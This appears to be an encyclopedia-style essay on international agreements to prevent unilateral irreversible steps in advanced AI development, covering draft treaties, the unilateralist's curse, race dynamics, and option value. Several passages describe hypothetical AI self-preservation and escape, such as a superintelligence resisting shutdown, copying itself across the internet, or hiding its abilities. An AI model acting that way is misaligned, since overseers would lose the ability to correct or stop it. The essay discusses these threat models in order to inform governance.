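# International coordination against unilateral irreversible actions: agreeing on what to prevent rather than on what to pursue

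## Two kinds of coordination: ruling out an action and pursuing a common goal

International coordination against unilateral irreversible actions is an approach to governing powerful technologies in which states, and sometimes companies, agree to rule out steps that any one of them could take alone and the others could never reverse. They do not have to agree on what kind of future to build. Much current writing on the approach concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and most of its leading developers are in the United States and China.

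In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems designing and training their own successors without human help. They write that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has not reached this point and that it is not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions are ready. By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Fortune (2026).

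Suppose that one company starts the process and each system builds a better one within weeks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses two results that the rest of the world might be unable to reverse. The company, or the state behind it, could gain a decisive advantage over every rival, or the systems could escape human control, and then the leader would lose along with everyone else.

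Governments that foresee an irreversible action might agree that nobody may take it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, drafts a treaty of this kind. Under the treaty's first article, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and stops anyone in its territory from doing so. A country that complies can remain a democracy or a one-party state, and can tax its AI companies or own them. It can also keep using today's AI, provided that its larger chip clusters operate under inspection.

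Governments could instead agree on what AI is for. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes this kind of agreement. The Conference is an international organisation based in China, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the proposal. It starts from the vision of "a community with a shared future for humankind" and the formula "People-Centered and AI for Good". Safety is one part of a larger programme, which calls for a system centred on the United Nations that would set technical standards, help poorer countries to build and use AI, explain AI science to the public everywhere and, in time, create obligations for states through conventions.

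Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for keeping agreement on what to prevent separate from agreement on what to pursue. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise leaders to settle "should we rush to build superintelligence?" before turning to "what should we do with it, if we could build it safely?" Part of their reason is strategic. They think that discussing what superintelligence should do makes it look like a prize for whoever builds it first, which encourages a race. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity." The advice depends heavily on their belief that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods kills everyone, including themselves. A government that thinks it could control such a system will still see it as a prize, and will want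 to know who gets it after any ban ends.

### The terms

An action is *unilateral* when one actor (a state, a company or a group) can take it without the consent of the others it affects. It is *irreversible* when nobody can undo its effects, or when undoing them would require more than anyone would accept. Irreversibility comes in degrees. An extinct species stays extinct, while the published files of a model cannot be recalled but may matter less as better models appear. An action can have one property without the other. A tariff is unilateral but easy to repeal, and a decision that all states took together could still be permanent. The proposal concerns actions that are both unilateral and irreversible.

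In *preventive coordination*, parties agree to rule out certain actions and otherwise remain free to pursue different aims. In *common-goal coordination*, they agree to bring about one particular outcome or form of society.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence similarly in their introduction, but the treaty text defines it as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty definition suits a preventive agreement because it identifies the technology by the outcome the parties want to avoid, but inspectors would have to recognise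 such a system before it exists.

A *directional ideal* is one that people use to judge which steps are improvements, without promising to reach it in full or impose it on anyone. A health ministry can rank policies by the ideal "nobody dies of a preventable disease" without expecting to eliminate such deaths. "People-centred AI" could work the same way, and its signatories would then be committing to much less than if they had signed a blueprint for society.

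### Why "most parties"

The proposal covers results that *most* parties regard as bad. Requiring all parties to agree would give a veto to the actor that is about to act, and unanimity is hard to reach in practice. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Letting any party's objection block an action would stop technological progress, since almost every large innovation has opponents.

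If only most actors agree to a rule, someone has to hold the rest to it. "Most" is also ambiguous, because a majority of states, a majority of people and a majority of the actors able to build superintelligence are three different groups. Scher and colleagues in effect count by power, since they make the United States and China the initial members of the council that governs their treaty and expect others to follow.

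Agreeing to prevent an outcome is easiest when almost nobody wants it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, as long as the dominant actors could have reached them by bargaining. An outcome that fits his definition is a strong candidate for prevention because hardly anyone would have to give up a result they wanted.

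### The argument, step by step

The case for starting with prevention runs as follows.

1. One actor can take some consequential steps without the consent of the others.
2. Nobody can undo the effects of some of these steps.
3. The parties disagree about the best future, but most of them agree that certain outcomes of such steps are bad.
4. An agreement to prevent those outcomes asks less of each party than an agreement on a common future.
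5. So coordination should start with prevention.

Premise 1 is a question for engineers and people who know the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ..." (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The letter points to an asymmetry, since one company can go ahead alone but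 achieves little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. And when many actors can each act alone, the least cautious tends to decide for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Sceptics doubt that any single step in AI development matters this much. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster and perhaps not, and does not see self-improvement as a game changer. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They write that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that its effect on the speed of AI progress is less clear. The disagreement is probably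 about this effect. If automated research only continues the present trend, rivals have time to respond to whatever one company does, and premise 1 loses most of its force for this example. The paper nevertheless recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

Premise 2 is harder to support with direct evidence because nobody has built a superintelligence, so it rests on reasoning about what such a system could do. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown, since a shutdown would defeat almost any aim it might have, and that it could spread copies of itself across the internet. Historical cases of irreversible change do not always fit premise 1. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies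 grew larger and tended to win fights over land. In Assadi's account, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves over thousands of years, although the early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased. No single actor decided this, so a ban on named actions would not have prevented it. The same could be true of gradual change driven by competition between AI companies.

The evidence for premise 3 comes from opinion research, public statements and moral philosophy. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members each adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Every member is guaranteed to reach a stable view, yet the community seldom converges on a small number of views. This supports the first half of the premise but leaves open whether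 members with different views would still agree about catastrophes.

Some support for the second half comes from a statement organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signatories at over 50,000, though they are self-selected and the statement binds no government. Scher and colleagues add that people can back a halt for different reasons. Some may fear an AI takeover and others war, mass unemployment or misuse, but the same treaty would serve them all.

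The World Internet Conference report argues that states already share a goal, because the legitimacy of most governments, whatever their political system, depends on protecting human dignity, welfare and safety. This seems right at that level of generality, but states still disagree when the goal has to be turned into policy. The same report condemns export controls and technological blockades as short-sighted, while controls on chips are an established part of US policy towards China.

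The evidence for premise 4, which is about bargaining, is the record of actual agreements. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. He also cites the successful international campaign against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Neither arrangement required the participants to agree on what a good society is.

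Yet "asks less" is ambiguous, and this seems to be the weakest point in the usual argument. A ban requires less agreement about ends but may require far more sacrifice. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Almost any government could endorse people-centred AI while giving up almost nothing. The claim that a ban asks less is plausible when the common goal is equally demanding, but false when a strict ban is compared with a vague vision.

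The argument also assumes that prevention leaves the later choice open. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea that humanity should first make itself safe and then deliberate at length about what is valuable, records an objection to this. Lowering the risk of catastrophe may itself require large irreversible decisions, for instance about global governance, which the deliberation was supposed to inform. If so, preventing first and choosing later are harder to separate than they seem. Creating a treaty body with the power to stop AI projects anywhere on earth, for example, would already be a choice about how to govern the world.

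### From prohibition to vision

Preventive and common-goal coordination are therefore the ends of a spectrum. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues rests on some judgments about what is good. Few would dispute its assumption that human life should continue, but some would dispute that the benefits of an early superintelligence are not worth the risk. The draft also includes a small proposal about what to pursue, since one of its suggested conditions for lifting the ban is a globally monitored AI development project. Yudkowsky and Soares have a more ambitious goal. They would like a future superintelligence to act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would converge on if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. They don't ask signatories to share this goal, and If Anyone Builds It treats the subject as a distraction for now.

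Other proposals go further towards pursuing a common goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) favours shared evaluation practices, technical standards and incident reporting, and notes that coordination "does not require identical regulation everywhere". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, want enforceable agreements on what safe development requires, and suggest that states might also cooperate on "minimal, shared standards" for the values an AI follows or for the process that selects them. This begins to address the question Yudkowsky and Soares want to postpone. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, combines the two kinds of coordination in sequence. Once AI crosses a defined threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene an international convention to work out how to govern what follows.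 He calls the kind of society to aim for viatopia, an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

At the far end, the World Internet Conference vision also includes restraints, such as early warning of major risks, compliance reviews and binding conventions. Its contributors would still clash over means with the American treaty drafters, Scher and colleagues, who rely on export controls to keep chips from countries outside their agreement. Washington and Beijing would jointly lead the coalition using those controls, which might soften the objection, but a government that stayed out would still experience them as a blockade.

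How close a rule is to the visionary end depends mostly on how much of life it affects, and its negative wording can hide this. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that avoiding every irreversible step for centuries would require humanity to put off settling other star systems, and might require rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. It also predicts harsh limits on economic growth. Each of these is a prohibition, but together they describe a social order that many people would reject. A ban on all irreversible change would settle many disagreements about the good life that a ban on one kind of AI training run would leave open.

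## How one actor's decision can bind everyone

A prohibition has to stop someone who would otherwise go ahead, so its design depends on why that actor would act when most others would not. The actor may have made an honest mistake about the effects. It may also want more of something than others do, fear that a rival will get there first, or expect to gain while others bear the losses. Real cases often mix these causes, but a remedy that works for one can fail for another.

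### Honest error

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take a step alone, the member with the highest estimate of its value decides for everyone, so the group takes such steps too often.

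Their model leaves out selfishness. Each of N actors wants to take the step only if its true value to everyone, V*, is positive. Nobody can observe V*, so each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. When the step is in fact harmful, an actor wrongly judges it beneficial with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of the N actors makes this mistake is

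P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten actors each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty actors, it is 64%. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, and the average estimate may be accurate. Bostrom and colleagues also model the actors' errors as normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If the true value of the step is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be positive. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

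The formula assumes that the actors err independently, which is doubtful for AI companies that hire from the same pool and read the same research. If they all made the same error, P would equal p however many there were. With independent errors, though, even a small p can make P large when there are many actors. If each of the 72 AGI programmes in the 2020 count had a 1% chance of wrongly taking a fatal step, the chance that at least one would take it would be just over 50%. Most of those programmes could not build a superintelligence, so this is only an illustration.

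Irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If others can reverse a mistaken step, the group mainly loses the effort of reversing it, though actors who disagree may waste effort repeatedly undoing each other's work. The curse can also make a group act too rarely when any one actor can block a step, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that every signatory must ratify before they take effect. An AI treaty with that requirement would have the same weakness.

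### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Under it, an actor who is acting for the common good and can take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's expected bias. The researchers describe three ways to comply.

One remedy is for the actors to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems, illustrates this with ten organisations that each have a 10% chance of misjudging a proposed campaign. The chance that none of them wrongly launches it is about 35%. If criticism from colleagues and other organisations cuts each error rate to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. But actors do not always know who the others are, and they can still disagree after a full discussion.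 When a discovery is dangerous, the disputed action may be telling others about it.

An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated the item's value (the *winner's curse*), so a rational bidder offers less than its own estimate. Similarly, an actor considering a unilateral step should ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had declined to take it, because only then does its own decision matter. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the resulting thresholds when true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should proceed on any estimate above zero, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for an estimate above 1.

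*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes a complication in this reasoning. Suppose three scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's private impression is right 75% of the time. If the other two would publish on any favourable impression, their silence means that both had unfavourable ones. Even if the third scientist's impression is favourable, the chance that publication is good is then only 25%, so the third should stay silent too. But if all three reason this way, they stay silent whatever their impressions, and no one can infer anything from their silence.

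Scientists can reduce the risk of a harmful publication if each one with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time when there are 15 scientists. The post's formulas then give a 43% chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper, compared with 99% if everyone with a favourable impression publishes. A beneficial paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, again assuming that the 15 scientists judge independently.

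Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations. Their remaining option is for actors to keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, though not that person's own errors. More practically, actors can follow existing law or hold a majority vote. Those who cannot communicate can choose to act only if they think a majority would agree. American microbiologists deferred in this way in mid-1974 by agreeing to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

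Deference is harder between countries. Where no international law applies, obeying national law only shifts the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country that views the step most favourably is the most likely to permit it. Someone also has to decide who votes. A vote among those able to act excludes the millions of people the step would affect. It also excludes anyone who could have built the capability but thought it too dangerous, so a vote on AI would lean towards the views of the states and companies that chose to build it.

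### Experiments on the curse

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave this way in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and laypeople played economic games.

In *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the experiment, Baldava describes one of the games, which uses two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a clue pointing to one box and is told the chance, between 51% and 100%, that the clue is right. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. In a large group, a player should insist on box B only if their clue for it is nearly certain, because someone is bound to receive a fairly strong clue that is wrong.

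Players hardly adjusted for group size. In Baldava's approximation to the experimental data, when the prize was one cent, they required about 76% confidence in groups of three and 77% in groups of fifty. The approximate game-theoretic optimum rises from 75% to 97%. These figures come from a modeller's fitted curves, so the gap between them matters more than their exact values.

Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes decline to act when acting looks right, because they dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reluctance was usually too weak to prevent excessive action, but it made such action less common when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions fit the few companies at the frontier of AI fairly well, so honest error may be less of a danger there than the formula implies. However, the companies are racing one another,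 unlike the players in these experiments.

Auction research suggests that people fail to consider what other people's choices reveal. Charness and Levin (2007) describe the winner's curse as among the most robust departures from theory in experimental economics. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) returns to a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts only bids at or above that value, so acceptance is a sign that the company is worth less than the buyer would otherwise expect. In one version, the rational bid was 3.00, a buyer who ignored this sign would bid 3.56, and actual buyers bid even more. In another version, the same oversight should lead to bids that are too low, and buyers did bid too low, so the error is apparently not just a lean towards action.

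### Free drivers

Better information cannot settle a dispute between actors who want different things. For example, a country that fears rising seas and a country that fears disrupted rainfall may agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to cool the planet.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studies this problem through solar geoengineering, which would put reflective particles in the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. Weitzman cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year, which a determined medium-sized economy could pay by itself. If three countries want cooling of zero, half a degree and one degree, the third can impose one degree on everyone. Weitzman calls this a *free-driver* problem, because the actor that wants the most sets the level for all. Cutting emissions creates the opposite problem,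 free riding, because it is expensive and each country is tempted to leave it to others.

Weitzman's remedy is to require a supermajority vote before geoengineering goes ahead. Suppose the only options are to geoengineer or not. Let λ be the weight on the loss to a country that gets geoengineering it does not want, and 1 − λ the weight on the loss to a country that wants it and does not get it. If a share s of countries is in favour, the total loss is λ(1 − s) from going ahead and (1 − λ)s from holding back, so going ahead is better only if s is greater than λ. If unwanted geoengineering is three times as bad as missing geoengineering, λ is 0.75 and three quarters of countries should have to agree.

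This rule helps clarify what "most parties" should mean. The worse an unwanted step is compared with a missed opportunity, the larger the majority needed to approve it should be, and a step that might kill everyone should need nearly unanimous approval. The rule also avoids the argument over who pays, which has held back climate agreements. Weitzman admits that the result depends on very strong assumptions, and somebody would still have to make a desperate country accept losing the vote.

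### Races

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that uranium fission might produce a chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues present this as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, but Rotblat's mistake was about a rival, and he would probably have kept quiet if there had been none.

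*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses how many precautions to take, but precautions slow it down. At equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely. This effect is strongest when taking risks matters more than skill. The encyclopedia entry *AI race* notes that the model fits any technology where the first team to succeed gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing safety.

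The most surprising result of the model in *Racing to the precipice* is that danger can increase as teams learn more about each other. This is plausibly because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that dropping a few precautions would put it ahead, and the leader can see this too. The result complicates arms control, because inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how advanced the rival is. Ideally, an agreement would let each side confirm that the other is complying while revealing little else about its progress.

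*Against racing to AGI* uses illustrative numbers to set out the incentives as advocates of racing see them. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is worth little without penalties for breaking it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs. They argue that racing exposes the racer to catastrophe as well, and that the winner may not gain the domination it expects. A country might still have reason to race if its opponent were certain to, but they think such certainty is implausible, and a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. If they are right, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and mostly needs reassurance that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Governments need not agree on which game they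 are in, but those that believe the first set of payoffs will want much stronger enforcement.

### Private gain

Some actors know that a step is bad for others and take it because it is good for them. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, like a factory's pollution. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats the curse as a special case of externalities and points out that remedies for the curse do not work reliably when the actors lack shared goals. A government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance over its rivals would not change course on learning that they object. It would need to expect a penalty or receive something in exchange for giving up the option.

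Outsiders often cannot tell whether an actor sincerely believes a action is safe or is acting out of self-interest. A company that wants the profits from a dangerous system has an incentive to present itself as sincerely more optimistic about safety than others, and it may partly believe this. Sharing information is easy and worth trying first, but an international agreement that relied on it alone would fail against actors who only pretended to be open to changing their minds.

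### Why restraint differs from other global tasks

Economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by what it takes to supply them. A *public good* benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. Some need only a *single best effort*, such as one country deflecting an asteroid to protect everyone. Limiting climate change depends on the *aggregate effort* of all countries. Eradicating smallpox depended on the *weakest link*, since the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. Common standards, such as those for measuring time, need only *coordination*, because countries have little reason to depart from a standard that others use. The last category, *mutual restraint*, covers things that states should not do, such as testing nuclear weapons.

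A rich country can pay for an asteroid defence by itself, but preventing a dangerous AI requires every country that could build one, including China and America, to hold back. Restraint looks more like the weakest-link case, where one country's failure can undo everyone else's work. The usual solution in such cases is to help the struggling country, for instance by paying for its vaccinations. But a country that breaks a rule of restraint typically has plenty of capability, and help would not change its mind.

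One advantage of restraint is that it usually requires no equipment and little direct spending. But a country that holds back gives up the benefits of acting and takes the risk that others will cheat.

For AI, the hardest disagreement may be over which category applies. A developer that expects to build superintelligence safely can see itself as making a single best effort for humanity, like the country that deflects the asteroid, while its rivals see a breach of restraint. Both descriptions fit the same training run, but the first is a reason to help the leading developer and the second is a reason to stop it. Geoengineering can be described in the same two ways.

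### In defence of acting alone

Many people who acted alone are now well regarded. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with his security clearance presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, goes much further and adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Hornbein argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways already hold people back. The case for stopping an action should therefore rest on its specific harms rather than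 on a general principle of conformity.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that the curse can exist even if acting alone has done more good than harm, because deference to authority may have held people back too much. Science now rewards originality, so this deference may be weaker than it was.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks that institutions often contain the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of drug testing exist to catch such effects. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong would worry about the curse where society lacks such safeguards: small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields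 and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would fall into all three categories.

That suggests limiting the argument to irreversible steps that could harm a great many people. This limit deals well with several of Hornbein's examples. A hospital that dislikes handwashing can stop, and Petrov helped to prevent an irreversible step. The model also assumes that people share an aim, so it never applied to Tubman, whose opponents did not share her goals. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, since most of those who kept quiet had been involved in the conduct the papers exposed.

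One commenter argues that past inventions are a poor guide to future ones. If one inventor had not produced the machine gun, another would have done so slightly later, but some future inventions could decide whether humanity survives. Another commenter replies that people in every age could have said this. That reply has some force against a general fear of new technology, but much less against a specific argument that a particular system could escape control.

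The limit does not sort every case correctly. Nobody can take back a leaked document, and a government that wants to stop a leak can always claim that it endangers the whole country. People often disagree beforehand about how large the harm would be. The limit would also have wrongly excluded Austin's rabbits, because a few animals for hunting would have seemed too trivial for any such rule.

A treaty can avoid some of this by naming the forbidden action in advance, such as training an AI system above a certain size, instead of asking each actor to judge the harm of its own plans. It would not cover dangers that nobody had thought to name, just as Australians failed to foresee the harm rabbits would do. But it would leave people free to publish, criticise and dissent, and it would depend on some of them acting alone. For example, an employee who reports a secret AI project may do so against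 the wishes of all their colleagues, and cannot take the report back.

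## What makes an action irreversible, and when waiting is worth its cost

A ban on irreversible actions needs a test of whether people could later restore what they valued, because every action is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can go back to the moment before it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a similar test, whether realistic means of restoration remain, and treats the severity of the harm separately. A society may be able to rebuild after a terrible regional war, but people might be unable to take back decisions they had gradually handed over to AI systems, even if the handover caused no visible harm.

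Some changes, such as death, are *physically impossible* to reverse. In other cases a method exists, but its *cost is prohibitive*. Australia could in principle hunt down every rabbit, but no government would pay for it. A change can also last because of *political entrenchment*, when the people who would reverse it no longer hold power. A dictator could restore free elections with a signature, and the only obstacle is the dictator's unwillingness.

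Some of these obstacles to reversal can disappear over time. Better technology can make an expensive reversal cheap, and rulers who block one can die or lose wars. Physical impossibility is permanent. Calling an action irreversible therefore requires predicting that the obstacles will last, unless reversing it is physically impossible.

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive economic upheaval, AI-triggered wars, engineered pandemics and police states built on AI surveillance. They consider AI that permanently disempowers humanity a more irreversible danger. But people can survive for a very long time under a government they cannot remove, so a survivable outcome may still belong on a list of things to prevent.

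### Five candidate actions

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. When a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can download them, and almost certainly nobody could find and delete every copy. The harm is less certain to last. Large models run on specialised chips, so governments could make published weights harder to use by controlling chips, and defenders may fix the weaknesses that the model helps attackers find. But the chip controls in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can run many published models. And if someone used the model to make a deadly pathogen, the deaths could not be undone, even if the model became obsolete within a year.

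Starting a self-improving development process is probably reversible at first, since the developer can still switch off the computers. It becomes harder to reverse if the systems become too capable for people to oversee, or if the developer gains a lead too large for anyone to challenge. The philosopher Toby Ord described the second possibility in July 2026. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady, but the first to trigger self-improvement could move many effective years ahead. Starting the process is the least clearly irreversible of the five steps, but the main reason to restrict it is that nobody knows when the process would become irreversible or whether people would notice.

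Creating a superintelligence that nobody can control is irreversible almost by definition, but it is uncertain whether a particular system would be uncontrollable. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe ways in which shutting one down could fail even if it had not copied itself elsewhere. It might be so embedded in power grids and financial networks that switching it off would wreck society, or it might hide its abilities until it was too late. They accept that none of this may happen. They also consider an AI that escapes control but behaves well, which they think would be far better than losing control of a hostile one. That outcome would still be irreversible, and nobody could correct the system if its behaviour later changed.

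Political entrenchment would keep an AI-assisted seizure of power in place, but for how long is very uncertain. Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused orders, officials changed sides, foreign armies invaded or the ruler died without an accepted heir. Automated police and soldiers might never refuse orders, and AI surveillance could expose a conspiracy early. This would weaken the internal threats to a regime but not the external ones, so a seizure of power in one country would be much easier to reverse than one whose leaders also dominate every other country. There is no historical case of such global domination to learn from.

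Self-replicating space probes would travel to other stars, build copies of themselves there and send the copies onwards. Nobody can build them yet, but if somebody could, the speed of light would make a launch extremely hard to undo. A second probe travelling at the same speed would never catch the first in flight. A radio signal could, but it might take a long time. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and its makers change their minds a year later, their message takes 99 years to reach it. The launch of a fast probe is therefore nearly certain to be irreversible unless the probe is designed to respond to recall orders, in which case it depends on the engineering.

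### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile when a step is irreversible, even if the step looks good on average. Arrow and Fisher made this argument about natural environments in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). An owner who preserves a wilderness this year and then learns that it has little value can still build on it, but an owner who builds first and then learns that it was precious cannot restore it. Preservation has extra value because it lets the owner use the new information, and an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves that value out. The argument does not assume that the owner dislikes risk. Claude Henry, a French economist, developed the same idea in 1974.

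Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, and people outside economics usually call it option value. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

A small example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a step is worth +100 if it goes well, with probability 0.8, and −200 if it goes badly, with probability 0.2. Acting now is worth

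0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Now suppose the decision-maker can wait one period and find out for certain how the step would go, but the delay costs 10% of the value. After waiting, they act only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72.

Waiting is much better, even though acting now has a positive expected value. But if the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, so acting now is better.

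Waiting can be worthwhile even when the information is imperfect. If a test gives the right answer 75% of the time in both the good case and the bad case, waiting for it is worth 45. At 70% accuracy, waiting is worth slightly less than 40, so acting now is better. Below two thirds, the test cannot change the decision, because the step would still look worthwhile after a bad result.

Delay can also be worthwhile if it makes the step safer. Suppose the decision-maker learns nothing about which case they are in, but safety work during the delay cuts the probability of the bad outcome from 20% to 10%. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200) = 63. Even a fall to 18% would justify the delay. A delay that brings neither knowledge nor safety only lowers the expected value.

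The example also shows why the argument does not apply to ordinary technology, where trying things and fixing mistakes is the better policy. If the decision-maker could undo a bad outcome and lose only 20 instead of 200, acting now would be worth 76, more than waiting is worth even with perfect information.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption matters a great deal for AI. Researchers can learn some things about safety during a halt by studying existing models, but other knowledge may come only from building more capable systems, and a halt would postpone it. The case for stopping frontier development is stronger if safety research can make real progress without new frontier models.

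### The cost of delay

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If a superintelligence would have cured a disease, a death from that disease during a halt is as irreversible as a death caused by a reckless launch. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares AI development to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who will eventually die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

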